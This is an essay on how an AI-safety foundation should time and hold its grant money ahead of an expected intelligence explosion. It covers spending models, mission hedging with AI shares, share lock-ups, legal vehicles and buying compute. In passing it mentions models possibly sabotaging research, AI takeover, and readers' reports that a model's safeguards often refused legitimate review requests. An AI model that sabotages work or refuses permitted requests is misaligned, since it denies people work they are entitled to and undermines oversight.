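The $100 billion a year in Manifund's example is also high. Alexander Berger, head of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, told Asterisk that AI-related philanthropic assets came to perhaps $400 billion in July. If donors spend 10% a year, that would yield $40 billion annually. In the same conversation, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, put the upper end at $50 billion to $100 billion. If donors instead give away 1.5% a year, as the rich have tended to, $400 billion would yield $6 billion. In Manifund's example, the patient donor's share falls by a factor of 20 if annual spending is $40 billion, and by a factor of 3.5 if it is $6 billion.

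These sums cover every cause. One commenter on the forum post expects most Anthropic donors to fund the kind of inoffensive safety research that AI companies already do, instead of efforts to slow AI down. If so, the new money will crowd technical alignment research, which the foundation funds, more than most other ways of reducing the risk. The money may also arrive soon. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a November interview in which MacAskill expects the charitable money from Anthropic's stock market listing to become available in stages over the next year.

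The table applies the test to the foundation over roughly three years. The figure of 4.4 for research gained per dollar is the $8,000 cost of an accepted result in the illustrative run divided by $1,800. The cost would fall to $1,800 if inference became free, an automatic check discarded bad runs, and twice as many runs succeeded. The figure of 1/4 for the value of an extra dollar assumes that AI safety funding keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the recent rate according to the forum post, and that the value of a dollar falls in proportion.

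| Case | Investment growth | Research per dollar | Value of an extra dollar | Chance usable | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to saving | 10 | 4.4 | 1/4 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| Inference becomes free, but people still check every run | 10 | 1.3 | 1/4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary stock market returns | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1/4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Other giving rises as in Manifund's example | 10 | 4.4 | 1/500 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
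| The same, but dollars lose value more slowly | 10 | 4.4 | 1/22 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The product ranges from 0.06 to 7.7, depending mostly on how much other donors will give and how fast extra money loses its value. A funder probably knows more about these two factors than about future share prices, and it can ask the other large donors about their plans.

A funder should multiply the terms within each scenario and then average the products, because the terms move together. Savings invested in AI do best when other AI donors are rich and time may be short. Suppose an AI boom and a slump are equally likely. In the boom, the foundation's savings grow twentyfold, but other donors are so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a twentieth as much as now. In the slump, its savings halve and an extra dollar is worth the same as now. A dollar saved is therefore worth 1 in the boom and 0.5 in the slump,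 compared with a dollar spent now. The average is 0.75, so the foundation should spend. Multiplying the average growth of 10.25 by the average value of 0.525 gives 5.4, which would wrongly favor saving.

### Spending sooner even with a large surplus

Stein-Perlman also advised philanthropists to spend more now, assuming that funding will grow and that they will either receive some of the new money or have fortunes closely tied to it. They would then have more money than they could use well, so a dollar saved today would add little. He wrote that he would want to spend faster if he were in the position of Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of today's AI safety funding. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving also wants to spend faster, partly because of the money that is coming.

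The foundation doesn't expect a windfall of its own. But if other donors with similar aims are about to have too much money, its savings would add to the surplus.

*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates the value of spending now and of saving, in units of a millionth of the value of preventing an AI takeover. Giving AI safety nonprofits another $1 million before the intelligence explosion is worth about 1.5 units. If donors instead save the money, earn the community's average return, and buy compute during the explosion, it is worth about 0.4 units, or perhaps 1 with better investments. By these estimates, saving is worth about 27% as much as spending now for an average investor and perhaps 67% as much for a very good one, so donors should spend the next dollar now.

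Yet the same writer would probably put most of the field's money into compute during the explosion, because nonprofits can't use it all. The post assumes that nonprofit spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6 times each year while savings double, so each year costs 20% less in today's money than the year before. The total is about $7 billion, out of more than $100 billion. Even if donors funded every good nonprofit generously, they would still have to save most of their money.

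Like Stein-Perlman's multiple of thirty, this conclusion depends on savings doubling every year. If they grow by 10% a year, eight years of the same spending costs about $63 billion in today's money, and the surplus from the $100 billion falls from more than $90 billion to about $37 billion. The values per $1 million are also one person's guesses, and the writer labels several of them unstable.

### What the spending-schedule models recommend

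A spending schedule is a plan for what share of its capital a funder spends each year. Michael Dickens built an early model for choosing a schedule for AI safety in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, all safety donors act as one. Once a decade they choose how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donors get value from the remaining capital; otherwise, everyone dies and the capital is worth nothing. The donors maximize expected value, counting each doubling of remaining capital as equally good.

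The inputs to the model, which Dickens calls a toy model, are the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed. Under the model, donors should spend at most 3% of their capital a year if the median date is 2050. They should spend 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is likely within a decade, and nothing for 50 years if the median is a century away. These rates are low in large part because Dickens gives value to leftover money. In an earlier version that didn't, donors spent a much larger share of their capital each decade, and under some conditions they spent all of it at once.

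*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) maximizes a more direct objective, the probability that AGI goes well. In its model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and spends on both research and influence over the companies building AI. Spending more in a year buys more of each, but with diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and the growth rate falls to 8.5% over ten years.

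Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little, the next ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. The model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, adds up the results with a small discount for other disasters, and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. These are the average rates it produced for 2022 to 2030:

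| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% a year | 15% a year |
| Medium | 30% a year | 12% a year | 10% a year |
| Hard | 35% a year | 8% a year | 5% a year |

When the problem is hard and AGI is distant, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close instead, the funder has no time to save and should spend at the highest rate in the table. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors, who were spending at most 3% a year, should spend at least 5%.

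Ignoring investment growth, a funder who spends 5% of their remaining capital each year will have spent 14% after three years. At 12% a year the total is 32%, and at 30% it is 66%. MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029 is therefore lower than any schedule in the table. Manifund's range is close to the schedule for medium difficulty and a 2040 arrival. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 would have to spend faster than Manifund suggests.

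Cook and Corlouer also tried a starting budget of $40 billion and found that the funder should then spend at a much higher rate. Stein-Perlman's lower estimate of the money now available is also $40 billion, so the spending rates in Cook and Corlouer's standard results may be too low for today. But the larger budget only about doubled the chance of success, from 32% to 67%, so a tenfold return earned by the whole community may be worth much less than ten times as much.

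Neither model is reliable enough to set a budget. Cook and Corlouer stress that the results depend on their guesses. They allowed for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder spend some of its remaining money quickly. A commenter found that the value of spending after the alarm changed with the units used for money. This error is large enough to make the exact percentages untrustworthy.

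### What changes when money buys research labor

Dickens assumed that funders can turn any amount of money into research instantly, and admitted that this was unrealistic. The assumption becomes more realistic once AI agents are good enough to do the research. Until then, funders still have to find people to pay. When a reader asked how the model applied to labor, Dickens answered that labor can be saved only by turning it into money and later turning the money back into labor, which might fail for lack of talented people. AI labor makes it much easier to turn money back into labor, so a funder who saves money is also saving research capacity.

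Cook and Corlouer assumed that diminishing returns stay constant over time, and listed this among their model's critical limitations. In a comment, Cook describes a way to relax this assumption. Spending *x* before the fire alarm buys *x*^η of research, and spending *x* afterwards buys *k* times as much, where *k* can be larger than 1. Cheap AI labor is one reason *k* could be large.

A simple version with two periods shows how this could lead to either 5% or 50%. Suppose quadrupling the spending in a period doubles the research it buys (η = 1/2). Savings grow by a factor *G*, and research from the later period counts *m* times as much as research now. The number *m* combines *k* with the chance that the money is usable and the effect of other donors. A funder who spends a share *s* now gets √*s* + *m*√(*G*(1 − *s*)) of useful research, and this is largest when

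*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + *m*²*G*)

If savings grow tenfold, the funder should spend 5% now (MacAskill's figure) when *m* = 1.4, and 30% to 50% (Manifund's range) when *m* is between 0.32 and 0.48. So the two sides may disagree by a factor of only three or four about how useful later research will be, which nobody can measure yet. The assumed investment return matters about as much. If savings grow by only 30%, the funder should spend 28% now even with *m* = 1.4.

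This formula fits a donor whose own spending is large enough to cause diminishing returns, such as the OpenAI Foundation or several donors acting together. It leaves out the possibility that early spending makes later research more productive.

### Whether early research adds to later work or multiplies it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) distinguishes two ways that human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI systems do much more, and the total has to be large enough. People sometimes say that research done now hardly matters because agents will do most of the important safety research during the intelligence explosion, which assumes the additive model. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the agents' work, and the better they understand the subject, the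 more they get out of the agents.

Suppose people have produced 100 units of research by the time agents take over, and the agents will add 900. If early spending bought another 10 units from people, the total would rise by 1% in the additive model. In the multiplicative model it would rise by 10%, because the extra research would also make all of the agents' work 10% more productive.

The right model seems to depend on the type of early work. Paying people today to think of more fixes for known failures looks additive at best, since Anthropic's agents gained nothing from experienced researchers' ideas. The agents may also soon make such work redundant. A good evaluation can score thousands of runs, so it looks strongly multiplicative. So does the ability to notice when a result is wrong. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post could get value from language models only on questions he could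 almost answer himself, because otherwise he couldn't recognize a bad answer.

Another reader doubted that subject expertise would stay scarce for long, and expected safety to be the bottleneck. Developers may have a more capable model that they don't dare use for research because they can't rule out sabotage. On this view, a funder should pay for scalable oversight and monitoring, which would let developers use stronger models at the same level of risk and would help with every other problem too. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can measure that risk, and that measuring it would take the kind of basic research the reader wanted to postpone. His reply is a fair criticism of precise risk estimates, but as the reader pointed out, a safety team can still say which of two plans worries it more.

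The same reader thought people should now work on safe ways to use AI for research, on conceptual and policy problems that AI will not speed up soon, and on problems that AI could speed up after a few years of groundwork. The last group is the most relevant to a funder who plans to buy AI labor later, and it includes the kind of work Wen and colleagues did on scalable oversight.

Manifund's points about time support spending early for similar reasons. New organizations need to find out what to work on, build trust among their staff and earn credibility with outsiders, and Carol N thinks this takes calendar time however much money they have. Grantmakers also need practice, and giving more now lets them evaluate more results before the sums become very large. Carol N doubts that a donor can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones and do it well.

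MacAskill partly agrees. He divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending now in ways that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, when the intelligence explosion comes. He thinks the third option will often look best. Manifund agrees, but thinks this option is much the same as ordinary giving, because a grant to a new research group both pays for research and establishes a group that can use more money in 2029. If Manifund is right, MacAskill's reasoning supports spending much more than his 5%.

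For alignment research, Manifund is probably right about some grants and wrong about others. Funding evaluations, or a group learning to check agents' work, prepares for later spending, while funding one more paper on a failure that agents can already reduce does very little. The foundation could therefore reallocate some of its $50 million before increasing its total spending.

### Why a small donor faces a different choice

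MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One reason is that organizations can absorb only so much money. A donor with $10 billion soon runs out of excellent grants and has to choose between saving and funding mediocre ones, but a donor with $20,000 can give it all to the best project they know. Stein-Perlman estimates that a small donor who finds even an average grant does several times as much good per dollar as a large donor does with its last dollar. For the small donor's waiting to pass the break-even test, an extra dollar later would have to be worth that many times more.

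Small donors are also worse placed to benefit from waiting. The 400-fold growth in the forum post depends on investing very aggressively, very intelligently and without paying tax, which few individuals can do. A person with $20,000 can't negotiate a compute contract or run a pilot large enough to measure a success rate, but they can help start a project that large funders can later expand. Some organizations may also need donors with no connection to AI companies to stay independent, which rules out Anthropic's founders.

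With $1 billion, the foundation is somewhere in between. Spending another $50 million a year would add about 3% to what philanthropists give to AI safety nonprofits, too little to change the value of the marginal grant much. But the foundation is large enough to run pilots, hire reviewers and bargain with suppliers. Because it funds only alignment research, it has fewer uses for money late in the intelligence explosion than MacAskill has in mind. Much of the new money may also go to the same research.

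Together these considerations favor the low end of Manifund's range. If the foundation gives $100 million a year, with most of the increase going to evaluations, oversight and people who can judge agents' work, it will have spent 30% of its present capital by the end of 2029. It would still have about $700 million, plus or minus investment returns, to buy AI labor. It should probably spend more than $100 million in 2027 if Anthropic's donors are slow to give, and less if it can't find enough evaluations and reviewers to fund.

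## Holding savings so that they can be spent when needed

If the foundation gives away $100 million a year, most of its money will stay invested for years. How much AI labor that money eventually buys depends on which assets the foundation holds until then, and on whether it can still sell them and decide how the proceeds are spent when it needs the money.

### Owning shares in the companies that create the risk

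Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, showed that a foundation may do better to buy more shares in a company it objects to. Endowments usually sell such shares or ignore the conflict. But if a foundation that fights climate change owns shares in oil companies and the world burns more oil, the shares rise, and the foundation has more money when it has more work to do. Roth Tran called this strategy mission hedging.

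*When to diversify* uses a broader term, mission-correlated investing, for any strategy that gives a donor more money when money does more good. The good a donor eventually does is the value of its portfolio multiplied by the good each dollar does. If the two rise together, the donor does more good on average, even if its average return stays the same.

Suppose the foundation invests $700 million for three years, and two scenarios are equally likely. In the fast scenario, AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of the three years, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good as in the slow scenario. A broad stock fund gains 30% in both. AI shares grow to 2.2 times their value in the fast scenario and lose 60% in the slow one, so their average gain is also 30%. In the last column, one unit is the good that $1 million does in the slow scenario.

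| Investment | Money in the fast scenario | Money in the slow scenario | Average money | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad stock fund | $910 million | $910 million | $910 million | 1,820 |
| AI shares | $1,540 million | $280 million | $910 million | 2,450 |

The AI shares do 35% more good than the broad fund with the same average amount of money, but only because a dollar is assumed to do more good in the fast scenario. If other donors became so rich in that scenario that a dollar did only a third as much good as in the slow one, the AI shares would do 35% less good.

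*When to diversify* tentatively suggests that the largest effects will be of this harmful kind and will come from owning the same investments as other donors with similar aims. That seems right for AI safety today, because the Anthropic shares already promised to public purposes give donors as a group an enormous hedge. The foundation should add to that hedge only if it expects very little of the money from those shares to reach alignment research in time.

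Roth Tran's result also doesn't establish how much a foundation should hedge. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* points out that the proof only supports putting more than zero into such assets, and extends the standard theory of portfolio choice to find an amount. In the example above, that amount depends heavily on how much more good money does in the fast scenario. Suppose that within each scenario, every doubling of the foundation's money adds the same amount of good, and that this amount is three times as large in the fast scenario as in the slow one. The foundation should then put 72% of its savings into AI shares. If the amount is only 1.5 times as large in the fast scenario, the best share drops to 29%.

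The example also overstates the gain from hedging because it assumes that AI shares track AI progress perfectly. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimates that a simple hedge portfolio would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. With that correlation, and shares as volatile as those in the example, the gain falls from 35% to about 10%. A custom contract that paid out according to AI progress would track it better but would probably cost too much. Under most of the assumptions tested in the essay, the next dollar did more good in an ordinary diversified portfolio with some borrowing than in a hedge.

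The essay sets aside whether AI shares are a good investment in themselves. MacAskill and Davidson want donors to own them because they think the market underprices AI, and a funder who agrees would buy them even if a dollar did the same good in every scenario. By contrast, *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt 2018) lists efficient markets among the conditions for hedging to be the best strategy. A funder should know whether it is buying AI shares as a hedge or because it thinks they are underpriced, since evidence that they have become expensive weakens only the second reason.

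### Concentration, conflicts of interest and crashes

A portfolio of a few volatile shares grows more slowly than its average return suggests. Shares that gain 50% one year and lose 50% the next have an average annual return of zero, but their owner has lost a quarter of the money.

Anthropic's first days on the stock market were a small example of the risk. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, reports that some buyers paid $111.50 a share on the first trading day, and that the price was below the $83 sale price by the following Tuesday. onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the low at $73 by November 27. The price had fallen 35% from $111.50 in little more than a week, without any obvious slowdown in AI research. At $73, the founders' $112 billion pledge is worth just under $99 billion.

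The shares could also fall because a company acts responsibly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic's draft prospectus warns that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and hurt its share price. If Anthropic stopped training a dangerous model, a foundation that owned its shares could lose money just when it wanted to fund research on the danger.

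Owning AI shares also gives a funder of safety research a financial reason to want favorable findings. Suppose the foundation owns $350 million of a company's shares and a grantee finds a serious flaw in that company's model. If publishing the finding lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses $35 million, probably far more than it spent on the grant. Even honest grantmakers might start to prefer research that is less likely to lower the share price.

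Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, dealt with part of this problem in 2025. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so its staff may face the same temptation.

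Mowshowitz's complaint that investing in AI speeds up the problem is weaker for a funder of this size. Summarizing Roth Tran's paper, the American Economic Association (2019) notes that there is little evidence that a single foundation affects a company's finances by trading its shares on the stock market. In such a trade, the money goes to the seller, not the company. A funder who buys new shares in a private placement does finance the company and should take the complaint more seriously.

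Roth Tran recommends mission hedging only to foundations that fight a specific activity, not, for example, to universities with broad aims. In the discussion of *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, one contributor adds that a hedge ties the funder financially to one cause. This is a small drawback for the foundation, since it funds only alignment research.

The foundation should probably hold no larger a share of its savings in AI stocks than a broad stock fund does, because so many other donors own little else. It should also keep about two years of grants, or $200 million, in cash and short-term government bonds. A crash in AI stocks would reduce what donors who hold Anthropic shares can give, and a funder with cash could then keep good research groups running. Buying compute in advance is another possible hedge, since its price should rise with demand for AI labor.

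### Lock-ups and promised money

A lock-up is an agreement by existing shareholders not to sell for a fixed time after a company goes public. It prevents a rush of sales from depressing the price. Because of a lock-up, many Anthropic employees have to wait until spring 2027 to sell their shares.

The restrictions end in stages. Employees and executives other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day. Four more releases, from December 15 to February 2, allow the sale of up to 1.3 billion shares. Up to 1.7 billion more can be sold after the annual results, and about 3 billion more after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on May 17 at the latest.

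The founders have to wait longest to transfer their shares. According to Financial Express' summary of the prospectus, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29% of their locked shares in the May release and the rest only in November 2027 or shortly before. Their equity was worth about $140 billion at the sale price, so they can transfer at most about $41 billion of it in May. If agents became able to do most alignment research in February, the founders would have only the cash from shares they had already sold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about $280 million of shares in the flotation, less than 2% of what he would give if the founders split the pledge equally.

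Anthropic employees will face delays in selling shares even after the lock-up ends. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes two early chances to sell, after which most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US regulators require at least 30 days between setting up such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. An employee who saw a breakthrough in June and decided to sell shares to fund safety work might have no cash until August.

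Other shareholders also know these dates in advance. Only about a tenth of Anthropic's shares are tradable now, and the May release alone could more than triple that. Earlier shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, so they would still make a large profit selling at half the current price. A donor who waits for May may have to sell alongside thousands of others.

The founders can also go back on their pledge, because they own the shares until they transfer them to a charity. A research group that hires staff relying on such a pledge could run short of money if the share price falls, the lock-up delays sales, or some of the seven founders change their minds.

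Much of the promised money is locked up until late 2027, but the foundation can sell everything it owns within days. It should be reluctant to give up this advantage by buying shares in private AI companies, however high the expected return. It could also make bridge grants to keep a research group going until a larger donor's shares become available, provided the group could survive if the donor never paid.

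### Foundation, donor-advised fund or company

US donors mostly choose among three legal vehicles. A private foundation is a charity with its own board and, usually, one main source of money. A donor-advised fund is an account at an existing charity. The donor gives the money to the charity permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants for the charity to make. A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary private company that its owner can use for giving, investing or other purposes.

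| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% of assets a year | None for each account under federal law | None |
| Public disclosure | Annual tax return that lists grants | The charity reports its total giving, but not each donor's | Voluntary |
| Control | The foundation's board | The charity, which usually follows the donor's advice | The owner |
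| Can pay | Charities, and others after extra checks | Mostly charities | Anyone |
| Owner can take the money back | No | No | Yes |

MacAskill's proposal is difficult for a private foundation to follow because the 5% rule requires it to spend about the same share of its assets every year as he would give away over the three years to the end of 2029. In practice, the rule isn't a heavy burden for most foundations. Together, foundations held $1.64 trillion at the end of 2024 and had to spend $82 billion, according to Giving Compass, but they reportedly gave $105 billion in grants that year.

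The minimum payout also rises with the value of the assets. If a $700 million endowment grew tenfold, the foundation would have to spend about $350 million a year, whether or not it had found enough good projects. US law taxes foundations on investments that put their charitable purpose at risk, so a foundation that wants most of its endowment in AI shares needs legal advice first.

Anthropic chose an LLC for its Public Benefit Fund, which the company will wholly own. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company wanted flexibility, since an LLC can both donate to nonprofits and pay specific groups of people directly. The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above an undisclosed baseline. If the board did so after the first such rise, the fund would own 7% of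 a company worth 50% more, and its stake would roughly double in value. The fund would then be an unusually strong mission hedge.

The fund does not have to give anything away either. Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) quotes Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, who points out that Anthropic could even take all the money back. A private foundation with the fund's stake of $55 billion to $75 billion would have to spend roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

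Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its equity out of lobbying and political giving. When it announced the plan, it had not explained how the fund would turn shares into donations. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, suggested that the fund could sell shares or use future dividends, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. The fund and the founders' pledge also depend partly on the same people. The seven founders, by majority vote, direct 50.1% of the votes on key company matters, including the election of some directors.

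Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, describes the trade-off in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*: the company keeps control of decisions, and transparency is voluntary. Public tax returns arrive late, though, which makes them less useful. The OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 were not in the news until December 2026. During an intelligence explosion, other donors would need that information within weeks.

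An LLC can buy AI labor fastest, since it can sign a contract with a cloud provider the same day. A foundation can also buy compute for its own charitable research, but has to document the purpose. A donor-advised fund usually has to give the money to a research charity that buys the compute. That works well if the charity is ready, and the donor avoids running an organization. The foundation should keep its present form, because an LLC's extra speed isn't worth letting the donor take the money back. It should also draft its contracts and grant agreements before it needs them.

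### When the holder's aims change

Value drift is a gradual change in what the holder of the money wants to do with it. Grantmakers leave, board members take jobs at AI companies, and trustees whose savings have grown tenfold may develop other priorities. MacAskill and Davidson count this among the risks of saving for a long time. If there were a 10% chance each year that the foundation's board turned to other causes, the chance of it happening within three years would be 27%, and the expected value of saving would fall by the same percentage.

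Their podcast episode, as Forethought summarizes it, discusses ways for donors to bind their future selves, such as irrevocably giving control of the money to independent foundations that must follow a constitution. The donor would write the purpose into the constitution, choose trustees who don't answer to the donor, and give up the power to change the purpose or replace the trustees. This commits the donor much more strongly than giving to an ordinary foundation, which can't return the money to its donor but can often change what it funds.

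Binding reduces the good the money does if the constitution turns out to be wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the best use of the money in three years falls outside the constitution's terms, and that the money then does only a quarter as much good. The expected loss is 15%, less than the 27% lost to drift without binding. But over one year, the 10% risk of drift might be too small to justify binding. These numbers are only illustrative. The constitution also becomes more likely to be wrong each year, because the field changes so quickly.

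The best way to keep a fund's restrictions from becoming outdated is to fix its purpose and leave the method open. A constitution written in 2022 that allowed spending only on researchers' salaries would have prevented the trustees from buying AI labor in 2026. One that allowed "work that makes AI systems act as their developers and users intend" would have permitted both salaries and AI labor. Trustees can still drift from the purpose, and a donor who has given up control can't correct them.

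The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie put what remained of his fortune into a trust that has made grants for more than a century. A fund for the intelligence explosion may instead need to spend nearly everything within months. Trustees used to preserving capital may hesitate to do that, so the fund's constitution should explicitly allow them to spend it all.

The foundation has less need for full independence than a single rich donor does. It could require two outside trustees to consent to any change of purpose and let its own board decide everything else. This would make it harder for the foundation to drift from its purpose, while still letting the board respond to new evidence.

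### How savings could become worthless

Mowshowitz warned that savings could lose their value because of extinction, loss of human control or an abundance of other funding. They could also lose their value if governments or companies stop honoring the owner's claims.

Some of these losses would be partial. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) includes Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a US sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, among the political issues around the IPO. Governments could finance such a fund by taking shares in AI companies, and populist anger about AI makes that more plausible than usual. If a government took half of every AI company's shares without compensation, a foundation would lose half its savings if they were all in those shares, and 10% if a fifth of them were. Heavy taxes on AI profits would have a similar effect. A funder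 can reduce such losses by spreading its savings across industries and countries.

Savings could also keep their value and still fail to buy good AI labor. Developers might reserve their best models for themselves, or a government might take over the data centers for military use.

Diversification doesn't help if property rights collapse altogether. A share or a bond is a claim that courts and police enforce, and a small group with control of very capable AI systems might have no reason to respect it. The only protection is to spend the money before that happens. The break-even test used a 70% chance that savings would still be usable. If the foundation lowers that to 50%, a saved dollar is still worth $5.50 spent now in the case most favorable to saving, but only about 70 cents with ordinary stock market returns.

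## Securing compute and model access in advance

By the time the foundation wants to spend its $700 million, other buyers may have already contracted for the chips. It could secure compute or model access now, but its suppliers might go bankrupt or the chips might sit idle.

### Shortages, rationing and price jumps

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June 2026 that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He estimated that perhaps 10 million to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. OpenAI had already stopped offering video generation by then. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

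A seller that is short of chips has to choose its customers, and a small charity paying the list price is easy to turn away. Serving another user of a frontier model takes a lot of compute that someone else could have used, whereas selling another software license costs Microsoft almost nothing. In *Cut Off*, Leicht therefore calls access to these models a zero-sum game.

The price of renting Nvidia's chips has also jumped. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents rose 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200 during 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January. Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that Nebius, which buys chips and rents them out, expects to sell all of its 2027 capacity, though Nebius benefits when customers believe this.

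A compute shortage isn't certain to last, and a funder who locks in a price today could easily be paying more than the market rate by spring. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a research firm's November 25 report that SpaceX had cut rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. Five weeks earlier, Elon Musk had told SpaceX's investors that other companies were relentlessly asking to rent more. Prices in the wider market were mixed that week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. Both are Blackwell chips.

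### Models that are not for sale

A funder with plenty of chips may still lack a good model to run on them. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from summer 2026, lists five reasons why outside researchers could end up with worse AI than a developer's own staff. The developer may never release its best model, or may use it internally for months first. Its safeguards may refuse legitimate requests, and it may charge too much or limit use. It may also keep outsiders from training the model on their own tasks. Money solves only the price problem and perhaps some of the limits on use.

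In late June 2026, the public could not buy access to the most powerful models at any price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. At the conference where Brockman spoke, an Anthropic executive said he did not know why the US government had singled it out. Anyone who had prepaid for Fable 5 that month would have had to wait or use a weaker model.

The situation has since improved. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is open only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations that apply, so an alignment group outside those fields can't get it by paying more.

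Several readers disagreed with the essay's view that safeguards probably wouldn't matter much. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for work on AI control. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, said Fable often blocked requests to review documents. These complaints concern earlier models, and Anthropic may have fixed some of them. A pilot would show the foundation how many of its grantees' requests a model refuses.

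Delays in release could matter more than safeguards, because a fixed delay costs more as progress speeds up. The essay illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model of AI progress. Each entry is how many times faster AI makes software research:

| Forecast date | Insiders with the newest model | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
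| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, outsiders lose less than a third of the speed-up in the first row and 95% of it in the last. The forecast is very speculative, and the author thinks the table overstates the gap because outsiders would do work that AI speeds up less than software research, but the direction is probably right. Government reviews may lengthen the lag. A US executive order of June 2, described by Founders Pledge (2026), has developers give agencies up to 30 days of early access to test models for cyber capabilities.

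The author also thought it more likely than not that developers would not sell superhuman AI researchers widely before superintelligence. Patient donors are saving money to hire these researchers. A skeptical reader asked how the companies would keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. That objection is strong while the companies depend on selling tokens, but weaker if they can earn more by using the models themselves.

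In November, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was under political pressure at the time. The access is for studying OpenAI's models and safeguards, so a research group that wanted to run thousands of agents on the same models would need a different agreement.

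A funder may be able to get such an agreement by offering the developer something it lacks. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast recommends "compute-for-access" to middle-sized countries, which would build data centers for a developer in return for model access. The foundation is too small for this. Ko reports that SpaceX's finance chief recently put the price of capacity slightly above $50 a watt. At that price, $100 million would buy at most 2 megawatts, while OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Bass and Ghaffary in *Sachin Katti*. But the donors who will hold Anthropic's promised shares could make a serious offer, and the foundation could ask them to include its grantees in any deal.

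### What a funder can buy in advance

There are at least five kinds of advance purchase.

| Purchase | Recent price or terms | Lead time | How it loses value | Security | Main counterparty risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | About $2 million to $2.6 million for a high-end machine (Chinese asking prices) | Short at a premium, longer otherwise, plus time to find a data center | Newer chips do more for the same money | The owner is responsible for everything | Late delivery |
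| Reserved cloud capacity | $2.74 an hour for an H100, $9.52 for a B200 | Short for a few chips; large blocks may be sold out | The lease outlasts the need | Shared with the provider | The provider goes bankrupt |
| Prepaid tokens | Public prices, or credits with an expiry date | Almost none | Better models, price cuts, expiry | The developer may see the research | The developer fails or withdraws the model |
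| Option or priority right | Negotiated case by case | Probably months of negotiation | The fee is lost if the right goes unused | Depends on what it covers | The seller breaks its promise in a shortage |
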